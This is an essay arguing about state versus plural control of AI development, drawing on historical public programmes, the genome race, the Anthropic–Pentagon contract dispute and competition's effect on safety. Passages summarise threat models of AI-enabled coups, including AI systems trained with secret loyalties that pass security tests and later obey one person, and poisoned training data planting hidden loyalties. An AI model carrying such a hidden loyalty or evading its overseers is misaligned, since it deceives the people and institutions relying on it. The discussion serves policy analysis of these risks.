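After OpenAI offered the government a 5% stake, R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* looked at three European companies with state shareholders. Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state kept a large holding after 1996, protected its old copper network while German broadband fell behind. In 2015 France temporarily raised its stake in Renault, spending about $1.3 billion, to defeat the board over voting rights. The third case, Airbus, fits less well with the essay's claim that the historical record "could not be more clear". Politics did make the A380 crisis of 2006 worse, as the French president and the German chancellor bargained over whose workers would lose their jobs. But European governments had founded Airbus because no private challenger to the American aircraft makers had appeared, so state ownership added a competitor to the industry, and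 Airbus went on to overtake Boeing.

### What public programmes have managed

Airlines and telephone companies are a long way from frontier research. These programmes are closer:

| Programme | Dates | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | 1942–46 | About $2 billion | Atomic bombs in three years |
| OGAS, a Soviet economic network | Proposed 1962 | At least 20 billion roubles planned | Never built as designed |
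| ARPANET (US) | 1966–90 | $1 million to start | Grew into the internet |
| Minitel (France) | 1982–2012 | Several billion francs | Millions of users, then displaced by the web |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92 | Over $400 million | Working machines that few people wanted |
| Operation Warp Speed (US) | 2020–21 | About $18 billion by the end of 2020 | Two vaccines within seven months |

The Fifth Generation project is the standard example of a government choosing the wrong design. Japan's trade ministry committed ten years to building computers that would use many processors in parallel to reason by formal logic. The engineers built them, but by then ordinary processors had become so fast and cheap that hardly anyone needed specialised ones. AI's later advances came from neural networks, which learn from data.

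However, American investors had made similar bets. Symbolics, which sold computers specialised for AI programming, filed for bankruptcy in 1993, and Thinking Machines, which built highly parallel ones, followed in 1994. The market was no better at predicting which AI hardware would win, but it included other companies, such as Intel and Sun, that had bet differently and carried on. Japan had such companies too. The ministry could never stop anyone else from building ordinary computers, which kept the damage from its mistake fairly small.

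Glushkov's OGAS network had no such alternative. When the Politburo refused to fund the full version in 1970, no Soviet company could go ahead with a smaller one, and the ministries went on to build separate systems that could not communicate. Benjamin Peters, a historian of media, argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) that rivalry between ministries did more to defeat the project than technology did, since each guarded its own data and budget. Because nobody tried to run an economy on a planned network, OGAS is poor evidence about whether one could have worked, but it is better evidence about the effect of a central veto.

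Minitel came much closer to success than its reputation suggests. The French telephone administration gave households free terminals, and by the 1990s millions of people were using them to book trains, check bank balances and flirt with strangers. *The Siren Song* lists Minitel among failed industrial champions, but that is a harsh judgement, because it put a large part of France online a decade before the web. Minitel was limited by having a single owner. The administration specified the terminal and the network, and anyone who wanted to sell a service needed its approval. On the web, people could publish whatever they liked, and they soon found uses that nobody in the administration had thought of.

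But the web ran on the internet, which began as a public project. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, put up the first $1 million in 1966 so that researchers could share scarce computers. Within a few years most of the traffic was email, which had not been the purpose. Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group, dates the internet's birth to 1 January 1983, when a common language first linked separate networks, and claims that government control had delayed it by as much as 17 years. This is hard to believe, since the Pentagon had paid for both the network and the common language. AT&T, the company best placed to build such a network, had dismissed the underlying idea in the 1960s, but it was a regulated monopoly, so we can't infer from its refusal what competing firms would have done. ARPA's money was public, but researchers decided much of how to use it, so decisions were fairly decentralised.

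The Manhattan Project was far more centralised, but it did not rely on one plan. Nobody knew the best way to separate the uranium needed for a bomb, so the project built plants for several methods at once, along with reactors to make plutonium. In July 1944 its scientists established that plutonium would not work in the simpler of their two bomb designs, so they abandoned the plutonium version of that design and reorganised the laboratory around the other. Warp Speed also funded parallel attempts. It backed six vaccine candidates using three technologies, and paid for manufacturing before the trial results were in. Regulators authorised two of the vaccines, Moderna's and Pfizer's, in December 2020, and others came late. Companies and public scientists shared the inventing. Moderna designed its vaccine with scientists at the US National Institutes of Health, and Oxford University invented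 the one that AstraZeneca made. Pfizer took an advance order for doses but no federal money for development. The programme still missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021.

Both programmes had a goal that officials could state in a sentence and a test that everyone would accept. The bomb would either explode or not, and a trial would show whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. Scientists already had good reason to think both could succeed. Under those conditions, a central authority can run its own competition and tell when to stop funding a losing competitor. Japan's trade ministry had a vaguer goal, a machine that could reason, and it chose the method before anyone knew what such a machine would require. ARPANET also ended up being used for something other than its original purpose, but the change did no harm because the agency had not committed to a particular use.

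### The genome race

These programmes are only roughly comparable because each had a different task. But a public project and a private company both worked on sequencing the human genome at the same time.

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990. Its planners expected to spend about $3 billion and finish in 2005. Twenty centres in six countries took part, and for years they mostly mapped chromosomes and improved their machines. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* reports that they had sequenced less than 15% of the genome after 11 years.

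In 1996 the main laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to release new DNA sequences almost daily. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the agreement, describes the dispute over it. The geneticist Maynard Olson boycotted the meeting because he thought laboratories needed more than a day to check that their machines were working properly. Supporters wanted to avoid duplicated work, keep large centres from exploiting the data first, and make it harder for anyone to patent raw sequences. A laboratory that refused risked losing its place in the project. The drug company Merck also favoured openness. It had already paid a university team to publish gene fragments because it feared that other companies' broad patents would obstruct its own research.

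In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the genome in three years. The public project mapped each region before sequencing it, while Celera broke the whole genome into random fragments, sequenced those, and used computers to put them in order. Venter planned to release data every three months, and *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts that when critics complained, he replied that quarterly was "a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". The public project asked for more money and decided to produce a rough draft first. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Budget* shows that American public spending rose from $304 million in 1998 to $361 million in 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the public project continued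 until April 2003. *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), from NHGRI, the American institute that led the work, puts the final cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars and reports that the project finished two and a half years early. According to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, the finished sequence covered only 92% of the genome, and another group filled the remaining gaps in 2022.

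Comparing Celera's cost of roughly $300 million with the public project's $3 billion is misleading, because sequencing the human genome took only a small fraction of the public budget. The rest paid for work on mice, flies and worms, new instruments and studies of ethics, among other things. Public research had also helped cut the cost of reading one letter of DNA from about $10 to between 10 and 20 cents. Celera used public results to put its fragments in order, according to an archived page from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

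Celera probably made the public project faster. After years of slow progress, the public laboratories brought forward their deadline within months of Celera's announcement, which is decent evidence that the rival mattered. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* reports that some people think the project would have finished early anyway.

Celera had to make money, so it restricted access to its data. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for it, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to turn a Celera gene into a product had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003 but, as Venter put it, "They didn't want to wait for it." Agres reports in *Dueling Databases* that the company made hundreds of millions of dollars from its database before it closed the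 service and gave the data away.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how Celera's restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been available only from Celera for a year or two. By 2009 researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. On those averages, Celera's terms prevented about 1,400 papers and 40 tests.

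The raw gap exaggerates the effect, because the public project had started with genes that doctors already cared about, so Celera's were less promising to begin with. Williams therefore followed the same genes over time and found that papers on them increased once they became public. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the 635 that it released in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene fell into, so the timing looks close to accidental. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but scientists' knowledge of what the genes do stayed about a year behind for the 2003 group. Overall, she estimates a 20 to 30% loss of later research and products.

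That finding takes Celera's existence as given. The world may still have gained from the company if it brought the whole genome forward by two years, and some of the lost research may have moved to other genes. A later study, Sampat and Williams's *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), also limits how far the finding extends. It compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications on genes and found that patents had no important average effect on later work. The results may differ because a patent publishes the sequence, while Celera's contracts restricted who could use the data. Celera's entry therefore probably helped discovery, though its secrecy probably hindered it. A government could have encouraged such entry with less secrecy by buying Celera's data and releasing it, an option that Williams mentions.

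### How much innovators keep

Celera charged fees to try to keep more of the value it created. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture only about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) restates this as $2.20 for every $100 of benefit and asks why innovators work for so little. Nordhaus suggested one possible answer, that they are too optimistic. If so, society gets many trials that a more realistic investor would not have funded.

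Nordhaus used the growth of productivity in American business from 1948 to 2001, rather than the benefits of particular inventions, to measure how much cheaper it became to produce things. He estimated that companies at first kept about 7% of the saving as extra profit, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year as rivals caught up. If an invention saves society $100 a year, the inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After ten years the inventor has received about $31 of the $1,000 saved, and the share keeps falling.

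When a trial succeeds, nearly all the gain goes to people who took no part in it, which supports the discovery argument. But the same fact is also an argument for public research, since a company that expects to keep 2% of the benefits will neglect a lot of worthwhile work.

Nordhaus's figure doesn't show that innovation is overwhelmingly good or that its harms matter little, as some people infer. It is a share of the measured gains, and the measurements mostly leave out harm to outsiders. If a product creates $100 million of value, of which its maker keeps $2 million, and does $150 million of damage to people who never bought it, the maker's share is still 2% but the world is $50 million worse off. An average over half a century of ordinary business also can't measure the risk of a rare disaster that didn't happen in that period. Nordhaus himself is unlikely to have drawn the inference,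 since he won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, which is this kind of damage.

### Why famous cases mislead

Nordhaus's average at least covers a whole economy. Arguments from history use a few famous cases, which writers pick because they know the outcomes.

If 1,000 start-ups and 20 government programmes each have a one-in-ten chance of success, about 100 start-ups and two programmes will succeed. Anyone who counts only successes will conclude that markets are fifty times better, although the success rates are the same. Comparing failures is also misleading, because a start-up that closes in its second year leaves few records, whereas a failed ministry programme leaves budgets, audits and angry newspaper articles.

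People who favour public direction also choose their historical examples selectively. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the big technology companies, observes that AI's boosters like to compare their plans with Apollo and the Manhattan Project, and it warns that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a nation competitive. Hardly anyone mentions the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon began in 1983, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The Pentagon spent about $1 billion on it but did not get the intelligent machines it wanted.

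A fair test would list every project that began in one field in the same few years, with its budget and stated aims, and then count the outcomes. The famous cases can show how a plan goes wrong, or how a government avoids relying on a single design, but not how often either happens.

### Where current AI came from

AI's own history combines public research and private investment. For decades most researchers preferred logic and hand-written rules to neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun kept working on networks anyway, and from 2004 a partly government-funded Canadian institute supported them. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two graphics cards. Nvidia had designed the cards for video games, so gamers had in effect paid for the hardware's development. In 2017 researchers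 at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI, a much smaller rival, was among the first to build very large language models. Private investors then paid for computing on a scale that no university could afford.

It is hard to imagine a committee in 1990 choosing this path. The idea survived because it had several independent funders, some of which did not need a profit. This supports the discovery argument but not the stronger claim that markets alone produced modern AI. Publication also mattered. If Google had restricted access to the transformer as Celera did with its gene data, OpenAI might have started building on it years later. The leading laboratories now disclose much less, and Williams's result is a reason to expect that some later research will be lost, though genes may be a poor guide to software.

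The number of independent attempts may also be smaller than the number of companies. Most leading developers train transformers on similar data, and they hire one another's staff. If they share a mistaken assumption, a fifth laboratory using the same method adds little, and a university group with a different approach may add more. If the method is right and progress mainly requires more computing, variety matters less and a few large developers may be enough. Researchers disagree about which is true, and much of the discovery argument depends on the answer.

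In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and named several companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, as national champions in particular fields. Alibaba has become a leading developer. But DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, whose best model is about three months behind the American leaders, were not on the list, because neither existed until 2023. Officials evidently could not predict who would succeed. They let unlisted companies compete, while requiring developers to register public chatbots and censor their output. Thierer urges America not to copy the "centralized approach favored by many authoritarian regimes", but China's approach to model-building has been less centralised than that phrase suggests. China's example indicates that a state can keep a veto over products and still get vigorous technical discovery, at least while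 it lets firms choose their own designs.

Some work on AI resembles Warp Speed. A government can ask for repairs to a specified set of software flaws, or for a test of whether a model helps people make a known pathogen, and can tell when it has them. It can then pay several teams and drop the ones that fail. It is harder to tell when someone has found out what AI is good for in a school, or how to keep a system far more capable than its makers under their control. Researchers do not agree on what would prove that they had solved the control problem. For problems of this kind it is safer to have several funders who disagree, and some of them will have to be public, because few customers will pay for the answer. Until its scientists can say how they would recognise AGI, a single national project to build it would have more in common with the Fifth Generation than with the Manhattan Project.

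## The argument from concentrated power

A single national project to build AGI would put somebody in charge of the result, which is dangerous even if the project picks the right design. The arguments from knowledge and discovery apply even to a central authority that means well, because it may go wrong through ignorance. A third argument for decentralised development concerns authorities that have bad intentions or later develop them. The argument is that whoever controls the strongest AI could rule other people without their consent, so nobody should control it alone.

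### Why rulers need other people

No ruler has ever governed alone. A president who wants to jail his opponents needs police to arrest them, clerks to keep the files and workers whose taxes pay for both. Any of these people can refuse, stall or do the job badly. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's own special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

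Technology affects how many people's support a ruler needs. Because bronze was scarce, a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Rulers later armed large numbers of men with iron, which was plentiful, and came to depend on them. Armoured knights returned the advantage to a small elite until firearms made mass armies decisive. Modern democracy mostly developed in the age of mass armies, when states also needed educated workers to pay for them. The pattern has large exceptions. Being needed gives people some leverage but does not make them free, as in the Soviet Union, where Stalin had both a mass army and an industrial workforce and ruled without the consent of either.

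AI could take much of that leverage away. A government with armed drones that pick their own targets would not have to rely on soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Secret police once needed huge numbers of informers, but a language model can read everyone's messages cheaply. If machines also did most of the work, a government could live off the income from data centres, and a general strike would barely hurt it.

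*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three routes to a seizure of power. A head of government or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to him, so that military robots pass every security test and later obey him. Or a few insiders could have sole use of AI that is far better than people at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design, and use it to build up their power until they can take over.

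Having many developers protects most against the third of these routes, because insiders at one company have no exclusive advantage if five companies have similar models. It also protects against secret loyalties if the army buys from several suppliers, as the Forethought report recommends, because a system with a secret loyalty then controls only some of the weapons. It does little about the first route, because a president who wants obedient machines can still buy them, and competition may lower their price.

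Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the first route requires machines that can do the physical work of soldiers and police, which current machines mostly can't. Surveillance and hacking don't need robots, so AI will probably weaken the checks on a ruler in those ways before it can replace soldiers and police.

All three routes also assume that AI systems do what their controllers want. There is reason to expect them to be more obedient than people, because a developer, unlike an employer, can decide everything a model sees in training, test it in millions of invented situations, and restore it to an earlier state if an experiment goes wrong. However, if MIRI is right that engineers cannot reliably give a mind the goals they intend, an aspiring dictator might lose control of his own machines. We should therefore worry more about who controls AI if it turns out to be easy to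 control.

### Naam's case for plural AI

Ramez Naam (2026), a computer scientist and novelist, argues in the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* for spreading AI's abilities as widely as possible. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at age three. His father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only after he could read uncensored books in America.

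Part of Naam's case is economic. People stayed with an operating system because their programs and colleagues depended on it, but they can switch between language models very easily. He therefore sees no natural monopoly in frontier AI. He thinks several closed developers are much safer than one, and that open-weight models add protection. The other part is about security. People who defend websites and power stations need strong AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, and developers could use their models to check one another's.

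Naam's earlier essay, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, explains why he thinks supporters of central control have the burden of proof. It contrasts a plural world with a "singleton" world, in which one superintelligence keeps everyone safe because trustworthy people designed it well. Naam argues that too much power in too few hands caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI comes mostly from thought experiments. He admits that a plural world will have accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects, but says the same was true of the printing press and the internet, which improved life overall.

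The evidence is less one-sided than Naam suggests. Every tyrant in his historical record depended on human followers, and the claim that AI will let someone do without them is as untested as the claim that AI will escape control. If experience is the standard, it supports a general fear of concentrated power but doesn't show how much AI adds to the danger. Naam also compares two extremes. A rule that every developer must test for a few specified dangers would not create a singleton, so a person can share his fear of one and still support the rule. His reply is that the remedies proposed for misuse of open models themselves make totalitarianism more likely. That is plausible for worldwide surveillance, but not for every testing requirement.

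Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a model "by itself" could pose "a material extinction risk". Some well-informed people think the world is close to meeting that condition. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in November that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He was speaking as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His figure is a judgement about what AI might be able to do, not a measurement or a forecast of extinction, but anyone who accepts it should find it hard to dismiss the possibility that Naam's condition could be met.

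The condition is also too narrow. A model that helps a dozen people start a pandemic is not dangerous by itself, because it depends on those people to act. Naam could learn that such a model existed and still prefer plural AI, even though the deaths would matter just as much as if the model had acted alone.

Some free-market conservatives worry most about a government with its own superintelligence, and David Sacks warned about a government AI in June 2026. A government with the only strong AI would already have police, prisons and tax records, while a company in that position would still have to acquire such things or win over the people who run them. But keeping AI companies private does not keep AI from the government, which is one of their customers.

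### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude, its AI model, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These are two of the uses that would most help a government rule without its people's cooperation.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180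 days. The designation also restricted contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism* reports that she found the government had failed to show any threat to national security. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* adds that she barred officials from enforcing measures meant to cut the company off from the federal government, because the measures punished it for protected speech. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her calling them "illegal and baseless".

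Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on a 2018 law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system to disrupt its use. Anthropic acknowledged that it trains restrictions into Claude. These had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in a military operation already under way abroad. The majority judges thought these facts gave the department good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. They rejected the free speech claim because, in their view, the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract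 term, not on its support for regulating AI.

The two rulings can both stand, since they concern different designations under different laws. But the judges understood the government's motives differently, and if both designations had the same motive, one of those interpretations must be wrong. CCIA, an association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the second ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk. A supplier that openly says what its product will not do is very different from a saboteur. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

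The dispute is decent evidence for keeping developers outside the state. If the government had owned the laboratory, Hegseth would have been giving orders to his own staff, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement. Because Anthropic was a private company, it could refuse, sue and partly win. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting their competitor.

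It is weaker evidence that competition prevents abuse. If nine companies refuse to help with mass surveillance and a tenth agrees, the government gets its surveillance and the nine lose a customer. A law against such surveillance would bind all ten. Allowing "any lawful use" leaves the limits to Congress and the courts. That is where they belong in a democracy, but only if Congress has written limits adequate for AI.

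The government's position also has some merit. Nobody elected Amodei, and his company has some power over the operations of an army that depends on Claude. A constrained thinker should dislike that too. It matters whether the restriction is open or hidden. Officials can buy something else if a company states its limits before signing, but a company that can secretly disable a system in the middle of a battle has the kind of power that the Forethought report warns about. Anthropic's contractual limits were open, but the department could not predict from the contract alone how a model trained on general principles would respond to every order.

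### How markets concentrate power

Rising training costs favour companies that are already large, because they can spread the cost over more customers. AI may also remove an old limit on the size of companies. A firm with a million employees is hard to manage because employees misunderstand instructions, pursue their own careers and sometimes resign. A firm with a million copies of one model has far less of this trouble. It can also justify spending a great deal on better control of the model, because each improvement applies to every copy rather than to a single employee.

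For these reasons some people expect AI to centralise power by default, with or without government involvement. The tendency towards concentration is real, but it has not yet produced a monopoly, and other forces work against it. Running a trained model costs far less than training it, so a skill that cost billions to produce can soon be available to almost anyone. Customers can switch easily, as Naam says, and the best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months.

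Regulation can concentrate power or spread it. A pause that bound every leading laboratory would let smaller ones catch up, whereas a pause that bound only half of the leaders would help the other half pull ahead. Someone who fears concentrated power therefore has to judge each rule by how it changes the gap between the leader and everyone else, rather than oppose all rules.

Anthropic's structure illustrates how few people may control a private developer. It filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Fortune, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), explained that outside shareholders will have almost no say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees are not allowed to own the company's stock directly. On nearly every other question, one special share, which the seven founders hold through their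 own company, carries 50.1% of the votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they will keep the vote after doing so. They lose it only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

The structure does not give one man control, and it separates the trustees from the profits, a sensible precaution that most companies do not take. It may also protect the company's safety policies from impatient investors. But that impatience was one of the outside checks on the founders. The structure replaces it with a trust that the public did not choose, and the company's documents allow the trust's powers to be amended. The structure therefore relies heavily on the virtue of perhaps a dozen people. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski made a related complaint in July, after Anthropic changed a model's behaviour without telling users and then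 reversed the change. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system". He was less troubled by the decision itself than by Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he shares these worries. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an August interview in which Altman warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI. He thought the fear of losing control to machines could help bring this about, because frightened people may feel they must protect the world and become willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes this as a dig at Amodei.

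The psychological point is a good one, because someone who believes that only his own laboratory can be trusted with a dangerous technology has an excuse for nearly any seizure of control. But Altman's company keeps its strongest models closed, so he is one of the few people who hold this power. In October he described three possible outcomes of AI development to his staff. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) lists them as an international inspectorate, a merger of the leading laboratories, and one company so far ahead that it can stop all the others. The headline of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* describes the last as a firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs" (AI chips). Altman rejected that outcome and preferred the inspectorate, but added that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind in the meantime.

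Every company has a reason to oppose a monopoly held by another company, so its statements against monopoly are weak evidence of how it would act if it took the lead. A promise would carry more weight if it bound the company in that situation, for example by giving outsiders a right to inspect its unreleased models.

### Checks on a state and on a few companies

A state with a monopoly and a small group of companies face different restraints, and AI could weaken most of them:

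| Check | On a state monopoly | On a few private companies | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters can remove the government | Voters can only choose the companies' regulators | Mass surveillance and tailored propaganda |
| Courts | Judges can rule against officials, who may not comply | Judges can rule against a company, and the state enforces the order | Rulers no longer need the staff who would insist on compliance |
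| Exit | People can emigrate, with difficulty | Customers can switch | One company's model becomes far better than the rest |
| Rivals | Opposition parties and foreign states | Other companies, and the state itself | A leader uses AI to widen its lead |
| Leaks | Officials risk prison | Employees risk dismissal and lawsuits | Fewer people take part in the work |

Elections are the most important advantage of public control, because they give influence even to people with no money to spend. But they work slowly, and it is hard to tell from the results what voters think of any single decision. A government could misuse AI for several years before the next vote, and use it to influence that vote.

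Exit protects only a company's customers. If the police screen a man's messages with its model, he has nothing to cancel.

Leaks have mattered more than formal disclosure in 2026. Outsiders learned what was in the White House's secret testing framework mainly because somebody talked, and Altman's remarks to his staff reached reporters through two people familiar with them. Leaks can only check power if there are many human insiders, some of whom will talk out of conscience or resentment. A laboratory that handed most of its research to AI systems would have fewer people who could notice a secret loyalty and report it.

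The greatest difference between a company and a state is that a company is subject to a state's authority, while a state has only other states above it. If OpenAI broke the law, a court could send officers to its data centres. This favours private development by several companies, as long as the state stays stronger than all of them. If a company became stronger than the state, this advantage would disappear and the public would be ruled by a company it had not elected.

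An informal partnership between the government and AI companies may be worse than control by either alone. When officials influence which models companies release without issuing a formal order, as they did in the summer of 2026, the government and the companies can each say the other made the decision. Voters do not know whom to blame, and a judge has no order to review. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic at least had a date, a legal basis and a signature, so the company could challenge it.

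### When splitting control helps

Dividing control lowers the chance that any one attempt to seize power succeeds, but it raises the number of people who might make one. Suppose *n* parties control comparable AI systems, each has a probability *q* of trying to seize power over some period, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability *s*. The chance that somebody succeeds is

1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ.

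With invented figures, and a 10% chance that each party tries, the results look like this:

| Who controls the strongest AI | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that someone seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 80% | 8% |
| Five parties that can readily stop one another | 5% | 2.5% |
| Five parties that can only sometimes stop one another | 30% | 14% |

Going from one party to five makes people safer only if each attempt's chance of success falls below about 16.5%, roughly a fifth of what it was. The formula treats every party as equally tempted to seize power, which is unrealistic. A monopolist with no one to restrain him may be more tempted than a company with four watchful rivals, and splitting control would then help more than the table shows. It might help less in a race, if each party tried to seize power for fear that another would do it first.

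Rivals are likely to stop one another if several conditions hold. They must be close enough in ability for the leader to fear them, and able to see what it is doing. They also need their own chips and electricity, or the leader's supplier could cut them off. They must be able to defend against an attack as well as retaliate. Defence is the weakest part of the analogy with constitutional checks, since nobody can reverse a pandemic the way a court annuls a decree. More owners means more danger when weapons are easy to use and hard to stop, and one reader of Naam's essay asked him to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

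Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, distinguishes two situations that people often lump together as "plural". In an AI oligopoly, a few systems compete in a fairly stable balance, while in a fully diluted world there are countless systems and none matters much on its own. The five parties in the table are an oligopoly, and so are today's leading laboratories. An oligopoly can protect people from a single ruler and still leave them with no influence, much as a medieval peasant might benefit from the rivalry of five barons but have no say in what any of them did.

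Naam hopes for something closer to the diluted world, in which billions of people have powerful AI. API access alone will not create that world, because a provider can cut users off just when access would matter. Open weights prevent that, but they do not give everyone who has them equal power. Someone with a laptop can run one copy of a modest model, while the owner of a large data centre can run a huge number of copies of a better one and have them all work on the same plan. To divide power as well as access, a country would also have to divide the computing, or make the people who own most of it accountable to someone else.

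Splitting control also achieves little when the separate parties share a weakness. If five companies use the same contaminated training data, they might all build systems with the same hidden loyalty. Nor does having several companies limit an official's power if all of them give in to that official. An army that wants protection from a disloyal supplier should therefore check that its suppliers train their models separately and that no single person can alter all of them.

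## How competition can reduce safety and human control

Having several developers makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but it may also make each of them less careful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier models, to give safety research time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government action might mainly protect established firms from newcomers. Voicing support did not oblige any of the developers to slow down alone. Even if all four men sincerely wanted a slower pace, they could fail to get it, because part of the harm from an accident falls on outsiders and a company that slows down alone may lose the market to one that does not.

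### Harm to outsiders

Neither the buyer nor the seller has a financial reason to consider an externality, since it falls on other people. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on testing that would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. On average, the testing would prevent $100 million of harm, five times what it costs. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the testing would save it just $10 million on average, so even well-meaning and well-informed managers could decide against it.

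The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, finds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. It gives the example of AI-made intimate images, which cause psychological and social harm to their victims rather than to the developer.

Externalities alone are not an argument against competition, because a monopoly or a government laboratory would also shift harm onto outsiders. But competition makes them worse by leaving companies less room to spend time and money on safety. A company without rivals can pay for the $20 million of testing out of its profits if its managers care about the harm. A company with close rivals would also lose sales to them while the tests run.

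### Liability, insurance and reputation

The usual remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm. With full liability, the developer in the example would save $100 million by testing, so it would test. No official would have to know which tests to run, because the decision would stay with the people who know the model best. Liability should therefore appeal to anyone who holds the constrained vision. Insurance against that liability turns a rare, huge loss into a yearly premium, and gives the insurer a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more.

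Liability works best for ordinary accidents such as leaked records or bad medical advice. A victim has to show which model caused the harm, which is difficult if thousands of people have altered copies of it. A company worth $5 billion can also pay for at most half of a $10 billion accident and half a percent of a $1 trillion one, so its reason to take care weakens as the possible disaster grows. Fire insurers rely on houses burning down at different times, but a flaw in one popular AI model could lead to claims from all its users in the same week.

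The United States met this difficulty with nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry a set amount of insurance and capped their liability beyond that. The public bears the rest of the risk. For AI, legal scholars have proposed that courts award extra damages after a small accident that could easily have been huge, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money. This would help if small accidents come before large ones.

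Companies can also profit from a reputation for care. A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that does not leak its customers' records. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses providers that sell models to other businesses. In its analysis, adding rival providers lowers the fees they can charge but does not change how much they invest in safety. So competition does not always erode safety. But buyers pay mainly for their own protection, and hardly any will pay extra for a model because it is less likely to harm strangers. Buyers do not always pay even to protect themselves. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, about 2% of buyers took them.

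### A model of a race

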